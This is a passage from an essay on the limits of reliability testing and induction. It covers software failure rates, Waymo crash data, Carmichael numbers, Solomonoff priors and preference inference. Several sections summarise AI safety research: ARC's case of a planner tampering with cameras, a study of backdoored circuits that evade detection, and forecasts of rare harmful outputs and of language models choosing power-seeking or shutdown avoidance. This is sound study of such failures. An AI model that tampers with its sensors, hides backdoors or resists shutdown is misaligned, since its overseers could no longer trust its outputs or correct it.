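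By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a test of one copy would run for 1.14 million years before the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

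Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait falls to 1.3 years. A flight-control computer receives at least ten inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip.

Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what someone should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. If she began by treating every failure rate as equally credible, the probability of at least t more hours without a failure is

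t₀/(t₀ + t).

An observer with a vague prior who has seen 1,000 hours without failure can give an even chance to another 1,000 hours, but only 0.1% to another million. To give an even chance to a billion more hours, she must already have seen a billion. Someone with a more confident prior can claim more, but the claim then rests almost entirely on the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to claim an even chance of a million more failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test must essentially have believed that figure before the test began.

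Finding and repairing faults does not remove the need for long runs, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and it takes another long run to be confident that it hasn't.

A company might instead cite the record of its development method. If the method has met the requirement in all of n earlier projects, and we started with no view about how often it works, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has an 8% chance of falling short. Even this figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software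 are.

### Driverless miles

Fatal road accidents are much more common than one per billion hours, but testing for them still takes a long time. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe. If R is the probability of getting through a mile without a death, and C is the confidence level, the distance is

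n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R).

At 95% confidence this comes to 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. By the end of 2015, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles.

These 275 million miles are a minimum, because they are enough only if no one dies. With one death, the same standard requires about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

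Google's project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They were covering more than 4 million miles a week, so they probably passed 275 million in early July. Kalra and Paddock's test also requires that nobody died, but Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. At the human rate, we would expect about three deaths in that distance, so even a record with no deaths would barely show that the cars are no more deadly than human drivers.

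The evidence about injuries is much stronger, because injuries are more common. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,026 expected for human drivers. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the reduction was 95%.

Waymo's figures up to March 2026 show that the second percentage is based on few crashes. The company reported 47 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark's 50, a reduction of 94%, which implies about 3 crashes. Some of that reduction could be luck. But if the cars' true average over that distance were 8 or more, they would have had three or fewer such crashes less than 5% of the time. So their rate of serious crashes is probably less than a sixth of the human rate, if the benchmark is right.

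TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

A fair benchmark is hard to choose. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars travel only on city roads the company has mapped in advance, so the national death rate is a poor comparison. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of the company's miles in California carry no passenger. Because an empty car has no occupants who could die in a crash, a fleet can have fewer deaths per mile without driving any better. On the other hand, Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) notes that roughly 32% of injury crashes with human drivers go unreported to the police, while robotaxi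 companies must report even minor crashes. Unless the benchmark already corrects for this, it makes human drivers look safer than they are.

Kalra and Paddock's calculation also assumes that neither the cars nor the way people use them changes. Strigini (2025), in a discussion among safety engineers in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepted that this assumption is normally false, since a company may update its software or expand to new cities. He still thought the calculation useful, because a claim that fails under the best possible conditions will also fail under worse ones.

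Derek Jones, who studies software engineering, objected in the same discussion that a fleet of 100 cars was unrealistically small. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow large numbers of the cars onto the roads, and that Jones's test would already require putting large numbers there.

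### Two reasons for passing a test

A crash is an obvious failure, but some tests, such as the Fermat test for prime numbers, can give the right result for the wrong reason. Even a perfect record on such a test may hide a second mechanism.

In the seventeenth century, Pierre de Fermat stated that if n is prime, then dividing a^n by n leaves the same remainder as dividing a by n, for every whole number a. A computer can test a number n by choosing a random base a smaller than n and checking whether the two remainders match. For example, 2^15 is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, while 2 leaves a remainder of 2, so 15 cannot be prime. The test is fast even for enormous numbers, and it doesn't require finding their factors.

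Some composite numbers (numbers with smaller factors) pass the Fermat primality test with certain bases. For example, 91, which is 7 × 13, passes with base 3 but fails with base 2, so trying a second base shows that it is composite. A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass with every base that shares no factor with them. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

The number 561 passes the test, despite not being prime, because 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, each of which is one less than a prime factor of 561. By Fermat's theorem, if a prime p does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. So if p is 3, 11 or 17 and does not divide a, then a^560 also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p, and a^561 leaves the same remainder as a. If p does divide a, both a^561 and a leave a remainder of 0. Since the remainders match for all three primes,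 they also match when a^561 and a are divided by 561, as they would if 561 were prime.

There are 78,498 primes below one million and only 43 Carmichael numbers. If we draw 1,000 numbers at random from the two groups combined, there is a 58% chance that all of them are prime. It takes about 5,500 draws to have a 95% chance of including a Carmichael number. Someone who had never heard of these numbers could easily conclude that the test detects primes and nothing else.

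The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, used this example to think about sensors. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes an AI system that predicts what cameras will show after each possible action, and a planner that chooses actions after which the cameras show happy people. The cameras would show this if people really were happy or if somebody had tampered with the cameras. In ordinary data, nearly all such pictures appear because people really are happy, just as nearly all numbers that pass the Fermat test are prime.

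But a planner does not choose actions at random, so it can run into rare failures much more often than a random sample would suggest. Suppose someone wants a prime with a further property that one in 10,000 primes and half of all Carmichael numbers have. Below one million, about 8 primes and 21 Carmichael numbers would have the property and pass the test. Most of the numbers found would therefore be composite, even though Carmichael numbers are extremely rare in a random sample.

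ARC hoped to solve the problem by looking at the computation inside the predictor, where tampering should involve a different mechanism. The question was whether a practical amount of computing could always distinguish two different mechanisms.

If x² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by a prime, then x itself must leave a remainder of 1 or −1. The Miller–Rabin test therefore takes a power that leaves a remainder of 1, halves the exponent and checks whether the new remainder is 1 or −1. For 561 and base 2, the powers 2^560 and 2^280 both leave a remainder of 1, but 2^140 leaves 67. This could not happen if 561 were prime, so it is composite.

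ARC's post reports no known case in which two clearly different mechanisms produce the same result and nobody has an efficient way to distinguish them. The post finds little reassurance in this, because the claim that such mechanisms can always be distinguished efficiently covers every possible computation, and it is hard even to define what makes two mechanisms different. Mathematicians had the Fermat test for primes long before they found better tests in the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive those automatically from the Fermat test. Similarly, training might give an AI system a predictor without giving anyone a way to tell its mechanisms apart. The post gives about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

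In 2024 Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu studied a related problem in which an attacker changes a circuit so that it behaves differently on one secret input, and a defender tries to notice when that input arrives. They proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can succeed for all circuits of reasonable size. Their proof relies on an attacker who deliberately scrambles the circuit, so it does not show that ordinary training would produce a mechanism this well hidden.

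### Forecasting failures from near misses

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing failed. Measuring how close each trial came to failing can provide more information. For example, engineers use extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries, but the public may send it billions. Because the answers vary at random, a query that nearly always gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance of this the query's elicitation probability. They can estimate it even if every answer in the test was harmless, by sampling many answers or by using the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers.

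Their method has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare it is.
3. Extend the line to find the highest score to expect among a larger number of queries.

If the line is straight, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold, and in this invented example it halves.

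| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A test of 1,000 queries, with one reply to each, would probably produce no harmful answers, but the forecast for 100,000 queries includes one that draws a harmful answer more than a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried this on models from the AI company Anthropic, using requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 100 to 1,000 test queries, they forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been much larger. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor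 of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

They also forecast how often a model would choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down, using multiple-choice questions and 100,000 sets of background instructions. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no instructions in the test had made the model favour the bad action, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

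The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, because checking forecasts for billions of queries would have cost too much. The test queries also came from the same source as the later queries. Jones and colleagues warn that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model, which would put some queries outside the tested range.

### When the rarest failures have their own cause

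Extending the line works only if the worst queries in real use are more extreme versions of the worst queries in the test. Suppose one query in a million contains a phrase that makes the model respond in a completely different way. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of missing the phrase. The ten highest scores will then all come from ordinary queries that nearly got past a refusal, and the line through them gives no information about the phrase's effect. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

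Carmichael numbers show the same difficulty. We could score each composite number by the share of coprime bases with which it passes the Fermat test. The number 91 passes with 36 of 72, so it scores exactly 50%. No composite number scores between 50% and 100%, so the Carmichael numbers, which pass with all of their coprime bases, do not continue a trend among the others.

Littlewood and Strigini thought ordinary software raised this problem generally. An engineer can expose a mechanical part to more stress than it will meet in use and, if it survives, infer that it will survive normal conditions. Software tends to fail because of a specific, unexpected combination of events rather than excessive stress. Elicitation probabilities provide something closer to a measure of stress for language models, but they may not predict every failure.

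Even after an extreme event, its cause may be unclear. In *Causal Fingerprints Reveal Hidden Mechanisms in Partially-Observed Dynamical Systems*, Jiang, Andreou and Chen (2026) compared models that had similar averages, variability and persistence over time but explained sudden bursts differently. In some, a hidden variable made the system unstable, so that it amplified its own movements, while in others the hidden variable pushed the system from outside. To bring out the difference, they calculated how much later observations would change a model's estimate of the hidden variable at each moment. The method needs a detailed record of a burst, so it cannot help a tester who has not yet seen a burst.

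### Trials that fail together

The rule of three also requires independent trials. Suppose a car's sensors always fail in a type of fog that occurs on one day in 100, and never fail otherwise. A tester who makes 10,000 trips on a single day has a 99% chance of seeing no failures. Using the rule of three, she would then put the failure rate below 0.03%, when it is 1%. If she made one trip on each of 300 days spread over several years, she would have only a 5% chance of never encountering the fog.

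*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also assumes that queries are independent when it forecasts the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds a chosen level of risk. If one query in 100,000 does, the chance for 100,000 queries is 63%. But people copy each other's queries. There may be a long period without failures until someone posts a query that works, and then thousands of others may send it the same day.

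Dependence also matters for designs that rely on backups. Suppose three teams each write a program for the same task, and the system uses whichever answer at least two of them give. If each program is wrong on one input in a million, and the errors are independent, two or more will be wrong on only about three inputs in a trillion. With independent errors, it therefore seems possible to show extreme reliability without testing for thousands of years.

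John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, using 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, even for teams that never communicate. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a random tenth of those and on no others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but here they fail together on one in 10,000.

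Testing for independence brings back the original problem, because joint failures are even rarer than single ones. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two of them would fail together about once in 3 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. Anyone who took that result as proof of independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

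## Simplicity as a reason to prefer one model

Someone who has tried the three-lever box only with C down has no reason in her record to bet that C does nothing, though she probably will. All sixteen rules that fit the record give it a probability of 1, so by Bayes's theorem the trials should not change the odds between those rules.

Suppose she began by treating all 256 rules as equally probable. C has no effect in 16 of them, so the probability that C has no effect was 1/16. Of the sixteen rules that fit the record, one is of this kind, so the probability is still 1/16. She should also give the lamp an even chance of being lit at any untried setting.

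Now suppose she favoured simpler rules, giving half of her probability to the 16 rules that ignore C and half to the other 240, with each half shared equally among its rules. The record leaves 1 of the 16 and 15 of the 240, the same proportion of each group, so the probability that C does nothing is still one half. But she should now give a 73% chance to the lamp lighting when A and C are up and B is down. The two priors lead to different predictions from the same record, which doesn't favour either prior.

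Data can favour a simpler model, regardless of the prior, if the more complex model spreads its probability over many possible results. Suppose a coin lands heads five times in ten tosses. If the coin is fair, this result has a probability of 25%. If all values of its bias are equally likely, then every number of heads from zero to ten is equally probable, so five heads has a probability of 9%. The result therefore favours the fair coin by 2.7 to 1. This doesn't help with the levers, or with polynomials that pass through the same four points as a straight line, because those models predict the observed data equally well, so a preference among them needs some other justification.

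### Green and grue

One could prefer whichever model has the shortest description. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how much this depends on the choice of words. He defined "grue" to apply to things that somebody examines before a certain time if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Let the time be the start of 2030. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and every one of them is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they disagree about emeralds that nobody examines until 2030. (No emerald has to change colour. If all emeralds are grue, the ones that come to light later were blue all along.)

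The natural objection is that "grue" mentions a date and "green" does not. Goodman answered it with a second word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before 2030 if they are blue and to other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define our words like this:

- green: grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen
- blue: bleen if examined before 2030, and otherwise grue.

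To her, our words are the ones that mention a date. Each vocabulary makes the other look artificial in exactly the same way.

The same thing happens with the box. We can call the lamp "lark" if it is lit while C is down or dark while C is up. The rule that C reverses the lamp then becomes "the lamp is lark exactly when A and B are in opposite positions", with no mention of C. The rule that C does nothing now needs an exception for when C is up.

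In 1960 Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein replied that the two vocabularies are not symmetrical, because people can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but need the date to tell whether it is grue. This is true of human eyes, but it is less clear that it gives a reason to expect green emeralds, since one can easily build an instrument with the opposite bias. A meter wired through lever C could show "lark" directly, and its user would have to check the lever to find out whether the lamp was lit.

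Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. "Green" has a long history of use in successful predictions and "grue" has none, so people should extend patterns that use "green". This describes what people do but does little to justify it, since a community that had always said "grue" would have an equally good record up to 2030. Other philosophers appeal to natural properties, which mark real similarities between things. Quine suggested in 1969 that natural selection gave us a sense of similarity that roughly matches them, because animals that generalised badly tended to die. But selection can only have removed animals whose way of generalising had already failed, so a sense of similarity that goes wrong in 2030 would have survived until now.

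### Weighing hypotheses by program length

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a measure of simplicity that seems to avoid the peculiarities of human language. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a hypothesis is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that writes it out. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a typical record of a million coin tosses has no program much shorter than itself. Solomonoff's prior gives a hypothesis a weight of about 2^−K, so each extra bit halves the weight. The formula is the chance of producing a particular K-bit program by tossing a coin for each bit. Solomonoff's exact definition adds up the chances of all the programs that produce the data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that counting only the shortest program does not give quite the same prior.

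Suppose a box has output 0 a million times. This fits "always 0", but it also fits machines like Moore's, which switch to 1 after some larger number of steps. The program for such a machine has to specify that number. An arbitrary number just above a million takes about 20 bits, so the machine gets roughly a millionth of the weight of "always 0". But the penalty doesn't always grow with the number. 10^100 is much easier to specify than most 50-digit numbers, so a machine that switches after 10^100 steps gets more weight than most machines that switch after a 50-digit number of steps.

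Solomonoff's prior comes with an impressive guarantee. Suppose a predictor loses −log₂ p bits whenever something happens to which it gave a probability of p. A certain and correct prediction costs nothing, and an even chance costs 1 bit. Let wᵢ be the weight of hypothesis i, and μᵢ(x) the probability it gives to a sequence of data x. A predictor that averages over all the hypotheses gives x the probability

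ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + … ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x).

Taking −log₂ of both ends gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) + log₂(1/wᵢ).

However long the sequence is, the averaging predictor's total loss exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most log₂(1/wᵢ), which is K bits if the weight is 2^−K. For example, if a rule with a 100-bit program predicts every digit correctly, the averaging predictor gives the correct digit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times.

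Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that results like this do not prove Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Some computer scientists have presented them as a proof, reasoning that Solomonoff's predictor gives shorter programs more weight and is reliable, so a preference for simplicity seems to lead to the truth. But the derivation above holds for any weights greater than zero. If we shuffled the weights of the first billion hypotheses so that some complicated ones outweighed simple ones, the predictor would still converge on the truth.

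His case rests on a theorem by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter. They proved that Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the ones that average over all hypotheses whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, using any prior that can be approximated in the same way and gives every such hypothesis some weight. So saying that a predictor prefers short programs, in this sense, means only that it assumes one of these hypotheses is true. The argument then shows only that predictors that make this assumption are reliable when it is true. Similarly, Gold's learner could list the machines in any order and still settle on the right one.

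A weak preference for simplicity is still unavoidable. The weights cannot add up to more than 1, so at most a million hypotheses can have a weight of a millionth or more. Beyond some program length, then, every hypothesis must have a weight of less than a millionth. But this does not determine the order of the first million hypotheses, or even the first billion.

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because it learns every computable sequence and no predictor that a computer can run does that. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed this limit in 1963 by constructing, for any such predictor, a computable sequence that goes against each of its predictions. Supporters answer that Solomonoff's method can still serve as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. Sterkenburg objects that, given a suitable choice of programming language, every computable method counts as an approximation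 to it, so the advice to approximate it doesn't rule out any computable method.

### How a change of language can reverse a ranking

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. Let P and Q be two languages in which one can write any possible program. Then there is a constant c such that, for every hypothesis h,

|K_P(h) − K_Q(h)| ≤ c.

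The proof uses an interpreter for Q written in P. Putting the interpreter in front of any Q program turns it into a P program that does the same thing, so K_P(h) is at most K_Q(h) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with P and Q swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter, which is the same for all hypotheses.

A constant can still be large enough to matter. Suppose that c is 100 bits, about as much information as 12 typed characters, and that two hypotheses have these lengths.

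| | Shortest program in P | Shortest program in Q |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 300 bits | 340 bits |
| Hypothesis 2 | 350 bits | 290 bits |

The theorem allows this because no length changes by more than 60 bits. A user of P gives odds of 2^50 to 1, or about a thousand million million to 1, in favour of hypothesis 1, while a user of Q gives the same odds in favour of hypothesis 2. A constant of 100 bits could reverse any lead of less than 200 bits, since one length can rise by 100 bits while the other falls by 100.

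If the hypotheses make different predictions, enough data will overcome a bad choice of language. For instance, 200 digits that one hypothesis predicts with certainty and the other treats as coin tosses would shift the odds by a factor of 2^200. If the hypotheses are data-equivalent and no further data are coming, the choice of language determines which one we prefer. That choice can be as extreme as we like, because any finite sequence is simple in some language. For example, a language could have a one-bit command for "grue".

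Nobody has found a convincing way to single out the right language. Sterkenburg reports that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to construct a machine-independent version of the theory, and concluded that no similar approach could completely remove the dependence on the choice of machine. Solomonoff long regarded this dependence as a serious flaw, but later accepted the choice as a way to put prior knowledge into the method. That seems right, but it means giving up the hope of using program length to decide what to believe before we know anything.

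### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, appear to show that no way of learning from data is better than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, discuss several versions. A simple one is:

Let X be a finite set of inputs, each with one of two labels. A learning method sees the correct labels of some, but not all, of these inputs. If every way of labelling X is equally probable, then on average the method mislabels exactly half of the inputs it has not seen.

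The box is a small example. Whatever a method predicts for the four untried settings, it gets all four right under one of the sixteen rules, three right under four rules, two right under six, one right under four, and none right under the remaining one. The average is two out of four, so someone who assumes that C does nothing does no better on average than someone who always predicts the opposite. Similarly, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes two scientists who have the same favourite learning methods but choose among them differently, and concludes that there is no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

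The weak point is the assumption that all labellings are equally probable. The same prior left our experimenter with an even chance at every untried setting, and would have done so however many levers she had tested. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, adopting it means assuming that nothing can be learned about new cases from old ones. Wolpert held that his opponents must justify using a different prior, and they reply that he must also justify his own.

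A weaker result holds without that assumption. Any method that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. In one textbook version, a method that is given data on at most half of the possible inputs has an expected error of at least a quarter in some situation where another method makes no errors. So every such method has a bias that suits some situations and not others.

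Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this is much less damaging than it sounds, because most standard learning methods need a model class as well as data. The model class is the set of rules the user is willing to consider, and the methods' guarantees are relative to it. Suppose our experimenter considers only rules that depend on at most two levers, and one of them is true. Then choosing the rule that fits the record gives the right answer at every untried setting, while predicting the opposite always gives the wrong one. So the theorems do not make these two methods equally good for someone who accepts the class.

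Guarantees of this kind often depend less on simplicity than one might expect. Suppose the class contains N rules, one of which is correct, and the learner draws m inputs at random. The chance that some rule with an error rate above ε fits all of them is at most N(1 − ε)^m. With 1,000 rules and ε = 1%, about 1,150 examples bring this below 1%. Because the bound depends on the number of rules, 1,000 very complicated rules would get the same guarantee as 1,000 simple ones. The guarantee covers only inputs drawn the same way as the examples, so it does not extend beyond the tested range.

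### Fewer changes of mind

The philosopher Kevin Kelly has defended simplicity in a different way. He argues that someone who prefers simpler theories takes the most direct route to the truth, meaning that she avoids unnecessary changes of mind. He does not claim that simpler theories are more likely to be true.

Suppose a physicist wants to know how many kinds of particle there are in some family. Each kind will turn up eventually, but there is no limit on how long it may take. She always answers with the number of kinds that have turned up so far. If there are two, she will say 0, then 1, then 2, changing her mind twice.

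A colleague guesses 1 before any kind of particle has appeared. If none appears for long enough, he has to switch to 0, or he would be wrong forever in a world with no such particles. The first kind may then turn up, and later the second, so he will have said 1, 0, 1 and 2, changing his mind three times. Anyone who guesses more kinds than have appeared, but is still sure to reach the truth eventually, can be forced into an extra change like this. In the worst case, he changes his mind more often than the physicist who kept to the simplest answer.

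But if the first particle turns up the next day, the colleague's lucky guess was right, and he has changed his mind less often than the physicist has. Kelly's argument concerns the worst case. It doesn't show how probable it is that the simplest theory compatible with today's data is true, and the physicist might be wrong for a thousand years. The argument also assumes that any mistake will eventually come to light. If two models are observationally equivalent, no future observation will make anyone switch from one to the other, so the argument gives no reason to choose either. It offers little help to someone who has to act now on what the box will do when C goes up.

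### Virtues and local facts

Simplicity is one of several qualities that philosophers call theoretical virtues, along with explaining a lot, unifying different phenomena and fitting in with the rest of science. When the data support competing theories equally well, scientists still usually pick one. Carrier, in *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube*, argues that such cases are useful to philosophers because the choice shows what scientists value besides agreement with the data.

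One of his examples is the problem ancient astronomers had in explaining why the Sun seemed to move faster in winter than in summer. In the eccentric model, the Sun moves steadily around a circle whose centre is some distance from the Earth. The epicycle model centres the main circle on the Earth and puts the Sun at the end of a short arm that keeps pointing in the same direction as it travels around that circle. The arm shifts every point of the circle by the same distance in the same direction, which only moves the circle off centre, so the two models give the Sun exactly the same path.

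Ptolemy preferred the eccentric model because it needs one motion instead of two. Someone could equally have preferred the epicycle model because it keeps the Earth at the centre. Each model is simpler in its own way, and both wrongly have the Sun going around the Earth.

Tulodziecki thinks this is typical. She argues that even if virtues were signs of truth, they would not generally break ties, because any theory good enough to be a serious rival has some. Philosophers have mostly assumed that they would, and have argued instead about whether virtues are signs of truth. On her "epistemic labour" view, a virtue counts in a theory's favour only when it helps the theory achieve a goal that scientists have at the time. Only a study of the particular case can establish this, and virtues break some ties but not others. Her view fits the history better than a general rule would, but it also separates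 a virtue's usefulness from the truth of the theory, since unifying two sets of results can be valuable progress even if the theory that does it is false.

John Norton goes further and denies that there are any universal rules of induction. According to his material theory, facts about a particular subject justify inferences in that subject. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argued that appeals to simplicity are usually a substitute for such facts. For example, people fit tide records with sums of waves instead of polynomials because they know that the Moon and the Sun drive the tides at regular periods, whether or not the resulting curve is the simplest. An electrician who opens a wall and finds a third switch would expect it to affect the lamp, because she knows why people install switches.

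Norton (2021) argues in *The Uniqueness of Domain-Specific Inductive Logics* that two rival sciences could not stay evenly balanced, each licensing the inferences that support it. If one theory has slightly more evidence, its established facts can justify further inferences, which extend its lead. When J. J. Thomson argued in the 1890s that cathode rays were charged particles, he could show that magnetic fields bend the rays as they would bend such particles. His opponent Philipp Lenard, who thought the rays were waves in the ether, could only suggest that the magnet somehow disturbed the ether. After that, the discovery that the rays leave a negative charge on a metal vessel looked like further support for particles and was hard to dismiss as an accident of the apparatus.

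Local facts can also mislead. Norton notes that the success with Neptune gave astronomers a reason to blame unseen matter for Mercury's orbit too. His theory also risks a regress, since each fact that justifies an induction needs support from another induction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that the theory escapes this, but they think a local view is closer to real research, where people question particular assumptions and not the uniformity of nature as a whole. The theory helps least with a completely unfamiliar box, such as Ashby's box from the flying saucer, because there are hardly any local facts to use.

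### Working out what someone wants

Even if everyone agreed on a measure of simplicity, it might not identify the right account of what is inside a system. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue this about human preferences in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were concerned with AI systems that try to learn what people want from their behavior.

They describe a person using two components. A reward function R assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p turns the reward function into behaviour, including any mistakes. The person's behaviour across all situations is then p(R). The observer knows this behaviour perfectly and wants to recover R.

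Imagine a man who loses nearly every game of chess. He may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. For any reward function at all, there is some planner that combines with it to give exactly his moves, so his behaviour alone rules out nothing. Three such combinations are especially easy to construct:

- He values nothing, and his planner produces these moves whatever the reward function is.
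- He values making exactly the moves he makes, and his planner always picks the most valuable move.
- He disvalues exactly those moves, and his planner always picks the worst one.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simplicity does not exclude these three combinations. Any planner and reward function together determine the man's behaviour, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to become a program for the behaviour. The shortest program for the pair therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Each of the three combinations needs only the behaviour and a few extra instructions, so in any reasonable programming language, all three are within a few bits of the simplest possible pair.

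A similar argument applies to the opposite reward function, −R. If p and R produce the man's moves, so does −R paired with a planner that reverses the sign of its reward and then applies p. The two minus signs cancel, and adding them to the description takes very few bits. Yet a machine that maximized −R would work against what he wants.

They also conjecture that the account most people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the simplest pairs. For instance, it would have to specify how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Judgments about what is rational also vary between cultures, and nobody has found a simple formula for inferring them from behaviour.

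Critics reply that these points show that the reasonable account is complex, but not that it is more complex than other ways of generating the same behaviour. Human behaviour is complicated too. If people have goals and pursue them imperfectly, the shortest program for their behaviour might represent those goals and imperfections. The three artificial combinations would then be slightly longer than the true one, because each would have to contain that program and add something to it.

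Another objection is that the argument would also undermine physics. One could describe the history of the universe with laws that do nothing and initial conditions that contain every later event, yet few people think simplicity is useless for finding laws. The two cases differ somewhat, because different laws usually imply different results for some experiment, while the competing accounts of the man agree on his behaviour in every situation, all of which is already known. But the objection shows that the artificial pairs can arise whenever someone divides a single pattern into two hidden parts, not only in psychology.

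The critics may be right that the conjecture is unproven, but the result about opposites does not depend on it. Even if the true pair is the simplest, its description may be only a few bits shorter than that of its opposite. A 10-bit difference gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 in its favor under Solomonoff's prior, but a small change in the programming language could make the opposite shorter instead.

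Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. They infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour, and suggest building some of those assumptions into machines. Their result assumes that behaviour is the only evidence. Recordings from the chess player's brain might show him comparing moves by how likely they are to win, which would count against the idea that he values nothing. But somebody would still have to decide which parts of that process are his goals and which are his mistakes.

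## What experiments and looking inside can settle

When an experimenter cannot choose between two models based on the data or simplicity, she may be able to get different evidence by intervening on the system or looking inside it. Intervening means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it takes.

Suppose that two quantities, X and Y, each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.6. Here are two possible models, both with bell-shaped random noise:

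- X causes Y: X varies at random, and Y = 0.6X + noise
- Y causes X: Y varies at random, and X = 0.6Y + noise.

If the noise has a variance of 0.64, the variable it affects has a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, as required. The two models then give exactly the same distribution of data, so no number of observations could favour either. For example, when X happens to be 2, Y averages 1.2 in both.

Now suppose the experimenter sets X to 2. If X causes Y, then Y will again average 1.2. If Y causes X, setting X overrides whatever normally determines it but does not affect Y, so Y will average 0. The average of 25 trials has a typical error of at most 0.2, small enough to distinguish 1.2 from 0.

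An average of 0 would not prove that Y causes X, because some third variable might cause both. Setting Y as well would distinguish these two cases.

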